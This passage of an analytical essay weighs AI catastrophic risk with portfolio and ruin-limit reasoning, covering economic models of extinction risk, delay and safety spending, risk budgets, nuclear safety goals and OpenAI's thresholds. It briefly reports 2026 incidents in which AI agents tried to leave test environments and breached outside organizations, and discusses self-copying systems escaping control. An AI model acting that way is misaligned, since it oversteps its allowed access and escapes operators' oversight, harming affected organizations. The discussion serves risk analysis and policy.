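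This is a strong reason to doubt high estimates of literal extinction, but a weaker reason to doubt high estimates of permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts question also covers. A system that controlled the world's armies, power grids and communications could permanently disempower humanity without finding every isolated village. A collapse of civilization with no recovery would also be ruin in the sense used here, even if millions of people survived. The split also gives little reason to doubt extinction if AI systems deliberately pursued the survivors, because the second probability could then be high.

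Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These answers are compatible, because someone can expect a good result and still see a serious chance of a terrible one.

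The evidence therefore does not establish that frontier AI could ruin society, or how likely that is. But half of the researchers who responded to the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 10 percent or more, so treating it as zero would take unusual confidence.

### Taking a deployment back

A hosted model is the easiest to withdraw. The developer runs it on servers it controls and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can switch it off for everyone if it turns out to be dangerous. This stops further harm, but it does not recover money the model has already sent or restore trust in a hospital that relied on its advice. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as customers reorganize their work around the model, so a developer may hesitate to switch it off even when it can.

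Released weights, the numbers a model learns during training, are different because anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Suppose 10,000 people download the weights and the developer then asks them to delete their copies. If each person independently has a 99.99 percent chance of complying, the chance that every copy disappears is about 37 percent. With a 99 percent chance each, it is less than one in 10⁴³.

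Released weights are a much greater concern for deliberate misuse than for accidents that users would want to prevent. A clinic would want to replace a copy that recommends the wrong doses, but someone who wants to use the model for an attack has no such incentive and can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

A developer can change a hosted model for all its customers at once, so one bad update can cause failures for all of them. People who download the weights may keep different versions, and they can test an update before installing it. A hosted deployment may therefore be easier to reverse but more exposed to simultaneous failure. Releasing the weights does not eliminate that exposure, since all versions may inherit a flaw from the original.

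Being able to switch a system off helps little if the operator doesn't know that it should. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), OpenAI's agents began trying to leave their test environment around July 9, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI detected the activity only after others had contained it and the FBI had been told. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company did not disclose it until July, and two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

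Such delays are much more dangerous when harm spreads. A harm that grows by the same amount every day is 10 times larger after 100 days than after 10, while one that doubles every 10 days is 512 times larger. A system that could copy itself to computers outside its operator's reach would be even harder to withdraw, because switching off the original would leave the copies running. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

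The record so far is much less alarming than that. The Hugging Face intrusion ended within three days, and Reuters' account of all the incidents describes breaches at a handful of organizations and no deaths. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model stopped once it identified its target as real. Outside testing, most losses from AI have been ordinary and recoverable, such as a discount invented by a chatbot or a copyright settlement.

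In this record, people stopped the systems, and the harm stayed small even when detection was slow. That is good evidence about those systems but weaker evidence about more capable ones, which might do more damage in three days or be better at avoiding detection.

### Which deployments portfolio reasoning can cover

Whether AI deployment is a catastrophic bet depends on the deployment, because the three properties vary so much from one to another. The table sorts some typical cases. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

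| Deployment | Would failures coincide or spread? | Worst plausible loss | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can gains elsewhere offset the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer-service chatbot at one retailer | Rarely | Refunds and lawsuits | Yes | Yes |
| One hosted model that handles payments for thousands of companies | Yes | Severe but survivable | Yes, at a cost | Only if the rest of the economy can bear it |
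| Released weights of a model with modest abilities | Sometimes | Fraud and other limited harms | No | Mostly |
| Released weights of a model that could help a small group start a pandemic | Yes, from a single misuse | Possibly ruin | No | Not if the loss is ruin |
| Highly capable agents with broad access, before or after release | Yes | Possibly ruin | Only if someone notices in time | Not if the loss is ruin |

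Most current uses of AI are like the retailer's chatbot. Some will fail, but a society that permits thousands of them can reasonably expect the benefits of the rest to outweigh the losses. Requiring every chatbot to be safe when judged alone would repeat the mistake of the old prudent man rule.

The risk from the payments model resembles the market risk that a trustee cannot diversify away, but the loss is finite and people would survive it. Someone has to decide how much of this risk the economy can bear, much as a trustee decides how many shares a widow's trust can hold.

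The benefits of a deployment can offset its harms even if it is irreversible. Once the weights of a modest model are released, nobody can recall them, and criminals will probably use some copies for fraud. But as long as the harm stays limited, the benefits to other users can still outweigh it, just as a trust can absorb a permanent loss on one holding.

Portfolio reasoning may not apply to the cases in the last two rows, because a pandemic or a loss of control could also destroy the gains from other AI systems. That does not settle whether to permit these deployments.

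Where the line falls between the middle rows and the last two is very uncertain. It depends mainly on what a system can do and what it can access, and developers may learn either of these too late. One model can run both a retailer's chatbot and an agent with access to thousands of computers. Users can also give a model new tools or retrain it after release, which might move a deployment from one row to another without any decision by the developer.

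Even rare sorting errors could matter a great deal. Suppose regulators classify 1,000 deployments as local, but each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging in one of the last two rows, where each deployment has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin. The total chance of ruin is then about 1 percent, although nearly every classification is correct. Restricting what a system can reach would reduce the damage from such errors, because a misclassified model that can only answer questions about refunds has far fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than one that can run programs on other people's computers.

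## When a chance of ruin could still be worth taking

Gains elsewhere cannot offset a deployment's chance of ruin, but the deployment itself may bring great wealth, or cures for diseases that would otherwise kill most people now alive. A decision maker can weigh these gains directly against the loss, as an investor would have to do with a venture whose failure could spread and destroy her whole fund. Governments already make similar comparisons for smaller dangers, such as when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. To do this for extinction, they would need to decide how bad extinction is and whose lives count, and estimate what would happen if people delayed the deployment or rejected it.

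### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI system that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent, compared with about 2 percent in ordinary American growth. It also carries either a 1 or a 2 percent risk of extinction, figures he made up for illustration. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that any survivors enjoy their higher consumption forever.

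Jones values the loss by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. In the United States, this implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent hazard therefore has an expected cost of 6 percent of a year's consumption for every future year that people could lose. Using the AI for one more year adds 10 percent to consumption in each of those years, so it is worth the risk. With a 2 percent hazard, the expected cost is 12 percent and society should not use the AI at all. The general rule is to keep using it as long as:

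Hazard × value of a year of life < growth rate

The value of a year of life, measured here as a multiple of annual consumption, rises as people get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they would give up more of it to stay alive. With a 1 percent hazard, society should stop taking the risk once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon this happens depends on people's risk aversion, γ.

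| Risk aversion (γ) | Best period of use at a 1% hazard | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, society should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the hazard is 1 percent, but none if it is 2 percent. At 1.5 percent, the best period of use is under seven years and the total risk is about 10 percent. Following this advice would require knowing the hazard to within a fraction of a percentage point, which nobody does.

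The size of the population and the length of the future do not affect the calculation, because everyone who would die in the catastrophe would otherwise enjoy the higher consumption. The calculation can be applied to an undiversifiable risk only because it leaves out the correlation between deaths, which is what makes the risk undiversifiable. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each individual has the same chance of dying in either case.

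Jones acknowledges that many people consider the two cases different, which could justify stricter limits. They have good reason to, because if a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can still raise children and carry on what the dead cared about. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make the related point in *The Economics of p(doom)* that reproduction hedges against individual deaths but not against extinction.

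### Why unlimited wealth may add little

In the table, tolerance falls sharply between a γ of 1 and a γ of 2, because utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Death scores 0, life today scores 6, life at ten times today's consumption scores 6.9, and life with infinite consumption scores only 7.

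If the alternative is today's consumption forever, even infinite wealth justifies a chance p of extinction only when (1 − p) × 7 is greater than 6, so the limit is one in seven, or 14 percent. In Jones's second model, people who refuse the AI still get 2 percent growth a year, which lowers the limit to 7 percent. If the AI only raises growth to 10 percent, the limit is 4.9 percent. With a γ of 3, the second model's two limits are 2.6 and 1.9 percent.

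Log utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any chance of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer a γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner also consider a γ of 1.5 realistic, based on studies of individual behavior. But those studies concern ordinary changes in income, and nobody has observed how people choose between a 55-fold rise in consumption and the end of humanity.

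Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does. Suppose AI cuts annual mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. A life then has a discounted length of 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 66.7 years with it. Since 75 percent of 66.7 is 50, the gain would offset a 25 percent chance of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

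With faster growth as well, the highest acceptable risk for a γ of 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. A 10 percent risk, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, would be acceptable if AI brought wealth and doubled life expectancy, but not if it brought only wealth. The upper limit on utility in this model does not cap the value of extra years of life, because each year counts separately.

### What value to give death

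Growiec and Prettner study a similar choice but reach much stricter limits. They imagine an AI that can do every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human welfare, consumption grows by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner acting for everyone should accept this AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but this appears to be a slip.) The limit is 45 percent with log utility and about 1 in 87,000 with a γ of 2.

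Much of the difference from Jones comes from the value assigned to death. Growiec and Prettner score death the same as life at bare subsistence, and their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At American levels of consumption, subsistence would then cost roughly a dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. If a year of life were worth six times annual consumption and nothing else changed, their limit would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

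The value assigned to death also explains why log utility seems reckless in Jones's model but extremely cautious in Kelly betting. A Kelly bettor must refuse even a tiny chance of total loss, because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. In Jones's model, a year of life has a utility of 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and death is a separate outcome with a utility of 0. Life today has a utility of 6, and life with 55 times the consumption has a utility of about 10. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of the richer life and a one-third chance of death has an expected utility of about 6.7, so it is better than life today.

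The logarithm in Jones's model describes only how much a living person gains from extra consumption, while the constant, 6, determines how much she loses by dying. Choosing log utility therefore doesn't settle how bad ruin is.

A dispute in climate economics concerned the same question. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to protect future consumption if the distribution of possible damage has a heavy enough tail and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He called this the dismal theorem. With a γ of 2, for example, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its previous level. If each further tenfold fall is at least 1/100 as likely as the one before, the expected value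 of a dollar saved for the future is infinite.

Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the result holds only under special conditions, including harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the worst outcome is assigned a finite value, the calculation gives a finite answer, but Growiec and Prettner's results show that this answer can depend heavily on the value chosen.

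### When refusal also kills

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to accepting a dangerous operation for a fatal illness. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves radically. Superintelligence might bring about that improvement. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines is safe.

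He estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67 percent.

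The 97 percent figure is a break-even point, not an acceptable level of risk. At a risk of 96 percent, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 to 56 years, but that average combines a 4 percent chance of living about 1,400 years with a 96 percent chance of dying immediately. As in the coin game, the average comes almost entirely from an unlikely outcome. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

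Bostrom allows for this reluctance with a γ of 0.26 for years of life, which he considers typical of studies in health economics. In the simple comparison above, this lowers the cut-off only to about 93 percent. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would have a cut-off of 50 percent. Bostrom also considers the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, but he suspects this view reflects the poor health and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He may be right, but no one has lived in good health for centuries, so people can only guess how much they would value it.

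Bostrom limits the paper to the subject of its subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and leaves future generations for later work. He states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The simple comparison also includes only two choices, launching now or never launching.

### What delay buys

Bostrom's second model adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Waiting costs lives, because some people die before the launch who might have lived to benefit from it. But it also lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone. Setting the cost of a little more delay equal to its benefit gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

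Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is annual mortality before the launch (1/40), m₁ is mortality after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already below this level, people should launch immediately. The table applies the formula to three initial risks.

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
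|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops | 69% | 19% | 3% |

When safety improves by 10 percent a year, the option of waiting lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 19 percent, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The wait should be short if progress is very slow, because delay achieves little, or very fast, because the danger soon falls to a low level. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent extends the wait in the 20 percent case from 8 months to 2.6 years.

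Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest after a superintelligent system exists but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. If safety tests are informative, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

This plan assumes that the system is much less dangerous before it is deployed. But the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and a pause before deployment would not protect anyone from a superintelligent system that escaped during tests. If escape were the main danger, the pause should come before the system is built, but Bostrom expects safety research to be slower then.

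Bostrom also warns that a pause might move development to less careful countries or secret military projects, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. Computing hardware could keep improving during a pause, making progress more sudden when it ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that current leads are only a few months, so this would not allow a long delay.

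If effective anti-ageing medicine came from another source, far fewer people would die during a delay in launching superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to spend those 50 years on safety. The case for an early launch therefore depends on superintelligence being the only quick way to get such medicine.

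### Paying for safety

Besides waiting, society can reduce the risk by spending money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much to spend. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

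In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's entire output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

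Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. There is little evidence on how effectively spending would reduce the risk from AI, so the average is less informative than the conditions that make spending worthwhile.

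Growiec and Prettner estimate that even with log utility, a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This estimate depends less on the value assigned to death than their limit on acceptable risk does. With Jones's value of a year of life, it would still be about 80 percent. Someone who would accept a large chance of extinction if it were unavoidable may therefore be willing to give up a great deal of consumption to reduce it.

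### Whose lives count

Counting future generations can greatly lower the risk of extinction that Bostrom's calculation would accept. Suppose that for each person alive today, 10 more would later be born and live for 80 years, and that superintelligence would either prevent their lives or leave them unchanged. Extinction would then destroy 800 further years of life per living person. Launching would increase the expected total only if (1 − x) × 2,200 were greater than 840, so the cut-off would fall from 97 to 62 percent. With 500 future people for each living person, the cut-off would be 3.3 percent, and with 10,000 it would be 0.17 percent.

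If superintelligence also lengthened future people's lives, they would stand to gain from it as well as lose from extinction. In one example from Jones (2023), every life, present and future, doubles in length and nobody discounts the future. Total years of life double, so a planner who wanted to maximize them would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. In another example with very little discounting, the limit is above 90 percent. Giving more weight to the future therefore does not necessarily favour caution when the only alternative is never to use AI.

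The result is different when waiting is possible. Future people lose little if the medicine arrives 30 years later, as long as it arrives before they need it, but they lose everything if humanity goes extinct. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found very long delays could be best from this perspective if they made extinction less likely.

The background risk of extinction then determines how long to wait. This risk is much lower than an individual's background risk of death, because people die separately and others are born. Humanity can survive ordinary mortality indefinitely, although none of its present members will. A small change to Bostrom's model shows how this affects the wait. Suppose a planner wants only to maximize the chance that humanity has a long future, and a successful launch would end all other risks of extinction. If m is the annual background risk of extinction and r is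 the annual rate at which the launch risk falls, she should stop waiting when the launch risk reaches m/(m + r). The table assumes an initial launch risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Whose future counts | Annual background risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% chance of death | 8 months | 19% |
| All generations | 1% chance of extinction | 8 years | 9% |
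| All generations | 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |
| All generations | 0.01% chance of extinction | 51 years | 0.09% |

Growiec and Prettner think humanity could expect to survive at least a few hundred thousand years if natural hazards were the only threat. They suggest that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would still keep the background risk below 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom expects other dangerous technologies to increase this risk. If he is right, and if superintelligence would protect people from those technologies, a long delay in building it is less attractive. But AI might make the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

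Discounting can hide a judgement about future generations. With a γ of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after that date receives about 0.28 percent of the total weight, which is why this limit matches their limit on the chance of immediate extinction. Many people who would accept a 3 percent discount rate for building a bridge would reject that conclusion about extinction.

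Caution can be justified without giving future people great weight, however. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Arguments based on the whole human future would also require extreme sacrifices from people today, and Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use such arguments to set policy. Jones's spending estimate of 15.8 percent also gives no weight to future generations. It rises to 29.5 percent when he counts as many future people as are alive today.

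### One decision for everyone

Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it, whereas a patient can decide for herself whether to have an operation. Even people who agreed about the dangers could reasonably prefer different launch dates. In Bostrom's model, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should stop waiting when the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11 percent.

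How much risk a person should accept also depends on their wealth. With a γ of 2 in Jones's first model, a year of life is worth 2.5 times annual consumption to a person with half the average consumption, and 13 times to a person with twice the average. The poorer person should accept a 2 percent hazard in return for 10 percent growth, while the richer person should refuse even a 1 percent hazard. This assumes that the poorer person would share fully in the growth, but the owners of an AI company might not arrange that.

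Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a reasonable answer to the assumption that caution is always fairer. People who would die during a delay have not consented to it either, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out both launching and waiting.

The two impositions are not quite equal, though, because a decision to wait can be reversed next year for everyone who is still alive, while a launch that kills everyone is permanent. Waiting also leaves time to ask people what they want. A trustee can take more risk for a young heir than for an elderly widow because each has a separate trust, but the old and the young would share a single launch and its risk.

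No existing procedure would combine everyone's preferences. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to gamble and may feel forced to by their rivals. Even if a model calculates the best choice for a planner acting for everyone, these people may not make it.

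## Prudence rules that limit the chance of ruin

The people who decide whether to launch a dangerous AI system may be unusually willing to gamble, so the rule they commit to beforehand matters. They could adopt a ruin limit, which caps the probability of ruin no matter how large the gains elsewhere. They could also ban every act that might cause ruin, choose the safest option, or weigh ruin against the benefits with no separate limit.

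### Four standards

An outright ban forbids any act that could credibly lead to ruin, however large its benefits. The precautionary argument of Taleb and colleagues supports roughly this rule. A developer could still release a retailer's chatbot after an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the worst effects would stay local.

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule called safety-first in 1952, the year in which Markowitz published his theory of portfolios. An investor picks a disaster level d, the wealth below which she does not want to fall, and chooses the portfolio that minimizes:

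P(final wealth < d)

Under Roy's safety-first rule, an investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest chance of leaving her final wealth below a disaster level, d. *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes the rule as also requiring her expected final wealth to be at least d. Suppose returns are normally distributed and she regards a loss of more than 20 percent as a disaster. A portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a volatility of 10 percent has a 0.6 percent chance of disaster. One with an expected return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent has an 8.1 percent chance. She chooses the first, although it earns less on average.

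Safety-first sets no upper limit on the chance of ruin. If the safest available option carries a 10 percent chance of ruin, an investor who follows the rule takes it. She will also give up any gain, however large, for the smallest reduction in that chance.

A cumulative risk budget is a ruin limit on a whole series of acts. If the acts have hazards h₁ to hₙ and the budget is B, the board may carry them out only if:

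1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ) ≤ B

For small hazards, the left side is close to their sum. The board can compare costs and benefits as usual within the budget, but no benefit is large enough to justify exceeding it.

Under the last standard, expected utility without a separate limit, the board assigns a very large but finite loss L to ruin. It goes ahead with an act if the benefit exceeds h × L, so a large enough benefit can justify a high chance of ruin.

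These standards can select four different options in the same situation. Suppose an engineered pandemic poses a 0.05 percent background risk of ruin over the next decade. A medical model would reduce that risk to 0.029 percent by speeding up vaccine development, but would add a 0.001 percent risk of its own. A general-purpose model and a set of highly capable agents would bring larger benefits without reducing the background risk. The loss from ruin is 500,000, in the same units as the benefits, and the budget for risk from AI is 0.1 percent.

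| Option | Benefit | Chance that the AI causes ruin | Total chance of ruin | Benefit minus expected loss | Standard that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0% | 0.05% | −250 | Ban |
| Medical model | 10 | 0.001% | 0.03% | −140 | Safety-first |
| General-purpose model | 300 | 0.02% | 0.07% | −50 | Risk budget |
| Highly capable agents | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.25% | 750 | Expected utility |

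The ban covers only the risk that the developer adds, so it leaves people in more danger than the medical model would. Safety-first avoids this mistake but does not account for the benefits of the general-purpose model. Expected utility selects the agents, which carry five times the chance of ruin that the board would face by doing nothing. This choice depends heavily on L, the loss from ruin. If L were above about 905,000, expected utility would select the medical model instead. The budget would rule out the agents at any value of L.

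### Spending a budget of one in a thousand

Suppose a board accepts a total chance of ruin of 0.1 percent over ten years and expects to make 20 major deployments. The chance of ruin per deployment can then average 1 in 20,000.

If the first deployment uses half the budget, the other 19 have to share the remaining 0.05 percent. Each can then have at most a 1 in 38,000 chance of ruin, so they must be almost twice as safe as the board planned. If the same deployment comes eleventh, after ten average ones, it uses up the rest of the budget, and the last nine have to carry no risk or wait for the next decade. A board that expects a few unusually dangerous but valuable systems should therefore save part of its budget for them.

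Deployments can also keep using the budget after release. A system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ruin each year uses an average share of the budget in five years. The developer can then switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall released weights, so it should count their risk for as long as people might use them.

If five developers each adopt a 0.1 percent budget, the total chance of ruin could be as high as 0.5 percent. It could be as low as 0.1 percent if all five systems would fail for the same reason and on the same occasion. Nobody is likely to know how much the risks overlap, so a regulator would be wise to assume that they add up. To keep the total at 0.1 percent, the developers would have to share a single budget, with each getting 0.02 percent, or 1 in 100,000 per deployment. A sixth developer could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares.

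If the board restores the full 0.1 percent budget after every safe deployment, the total risk over many deployments has no cap. Even a budget that renews only once a decade allows a 9.5 percent chance of ruin over a thousand years. After ten safe deployments, the board might argue that it can have the full budget again because those risks did no harm. That argument is partly right, since a danger that has passed cannot hurt anyone, but it does not limit the total risk from future deployments.

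Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because it weighs the risk of each deployment the same way whatever happened before. A budget is more like a promise about a whole series of decisions, the kind people make when they expect to be tempted later. It would do little good if the board could reset it whenever it became inconvenient.

### Room for a limit in existing law

A trustee could adopt a ruin limit under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. Under Utah's version, she must exercise "reasonable care, skill, and caution" and consider the terms of the trust, the beneficiaries' other resources and their need to preserve capital. If the beneficiaries have no other income, she could reasonably cap the chance of losing half the fund at 1 percent. The settlor could also write such a limit into the trust's terms.

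The Act does not require a limit on the chance of ruin, and the word "caution" sets no numerical limit. The exception for special circumstances would not help either, because it lets a trustee diversify less, which can make a large loss more likely.

American pension law seems closer to Roy's rule. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires those who run a pension plan to diversify its investments "so as to minimize the risk of large losses", unless it is clearly prudent not to. But this duty covers only losses that diversification can reduce. A plan that owns thousands of stocks in many industries can comply and still lose a third of its value in a crash.

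None of these duties applies to the release of an AI model. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI's potential to cause extinction, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. They base this duty on the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law.

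The argument depends on the status of the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. A duty to take preventive measures also does not specify which ones. A state could satisfy it by requiring safety tests, without adopting a ban or a numerical limit.

### Safety goals for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators already set numerical goals for acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near a plant, to no more than 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. If a person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, the first goal allows the plant to add up to 1 in 2 million.

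NRC staff note that the policy statement containing these goals "was not a regulation". It still influenced the commission's decisions, including its guidelines on when to require improvements at existing plants. A numerical goal can therefore be useful even if regulators never prosecute anyone for missing it.

The goals measure the risk to an individual, so they represent catastrophes poorly. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing all 10,000 residents of a town. Under the goals, this counts the same as each resident facing a separate hazard, with the same odds, that could kill only her. Jones's calculation for AI has the same omission. In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the commission's advisers recommended considering additional limits on total deaths and land contamination, which would address part of this gap.

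Even so, the nuclear goal is much stricter than the board's budget. A risk of 1 in 2 million a year adds up to 1 in 200,000 over ten years, while the board would allow 1 in 1,000. If everyone on Earth counted as a neighbour of the AI system, the board would expose each of them to 200 times the risk the nuclear goal allows.

The comparison is rough, because the goal applies to each plant separately while the board's budget covers 20 deployments. Engineers can also estimate the risk from a reactor by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which they have observed for decades. AI developers have no comparable record for the ways a model might cause ruin.

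### OpenAI's thresholds

AI developers have adopted thresholds too, but they define them by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

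This standard is absolute in form, because it doesn't mention what competitors are doing. But "sufficiently" could mean a chance of ruin of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and the company's own leaders interpret it. The framework also has an exception, quoted by AiNews, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it decided that its Astra models might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until it had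 more evidence of alignment. The threshold therefore had consequences, although the decision also followed the Hugging Face breach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was then preparing a new version of its rules.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

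By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the training environment.

A safety case is a way of presenting evidence, so it still needs a standard for acceptable risk. The same safety case might satisfy a board that allows a 1 percent chance of ruin but not one that allows only 1 in 20,000.

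On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter greatly.

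Limiting a model's capability is a bit like limiting a car's speed, which is related to the chance of a crash and much easier to measure. But engineers know roughly how speed affects crashes, while nobody knows what chance of ruin corresponds to a given perplexity. Two equally capable models could also have very different goals or safeguards.

### Anthropic's move to comparative limits

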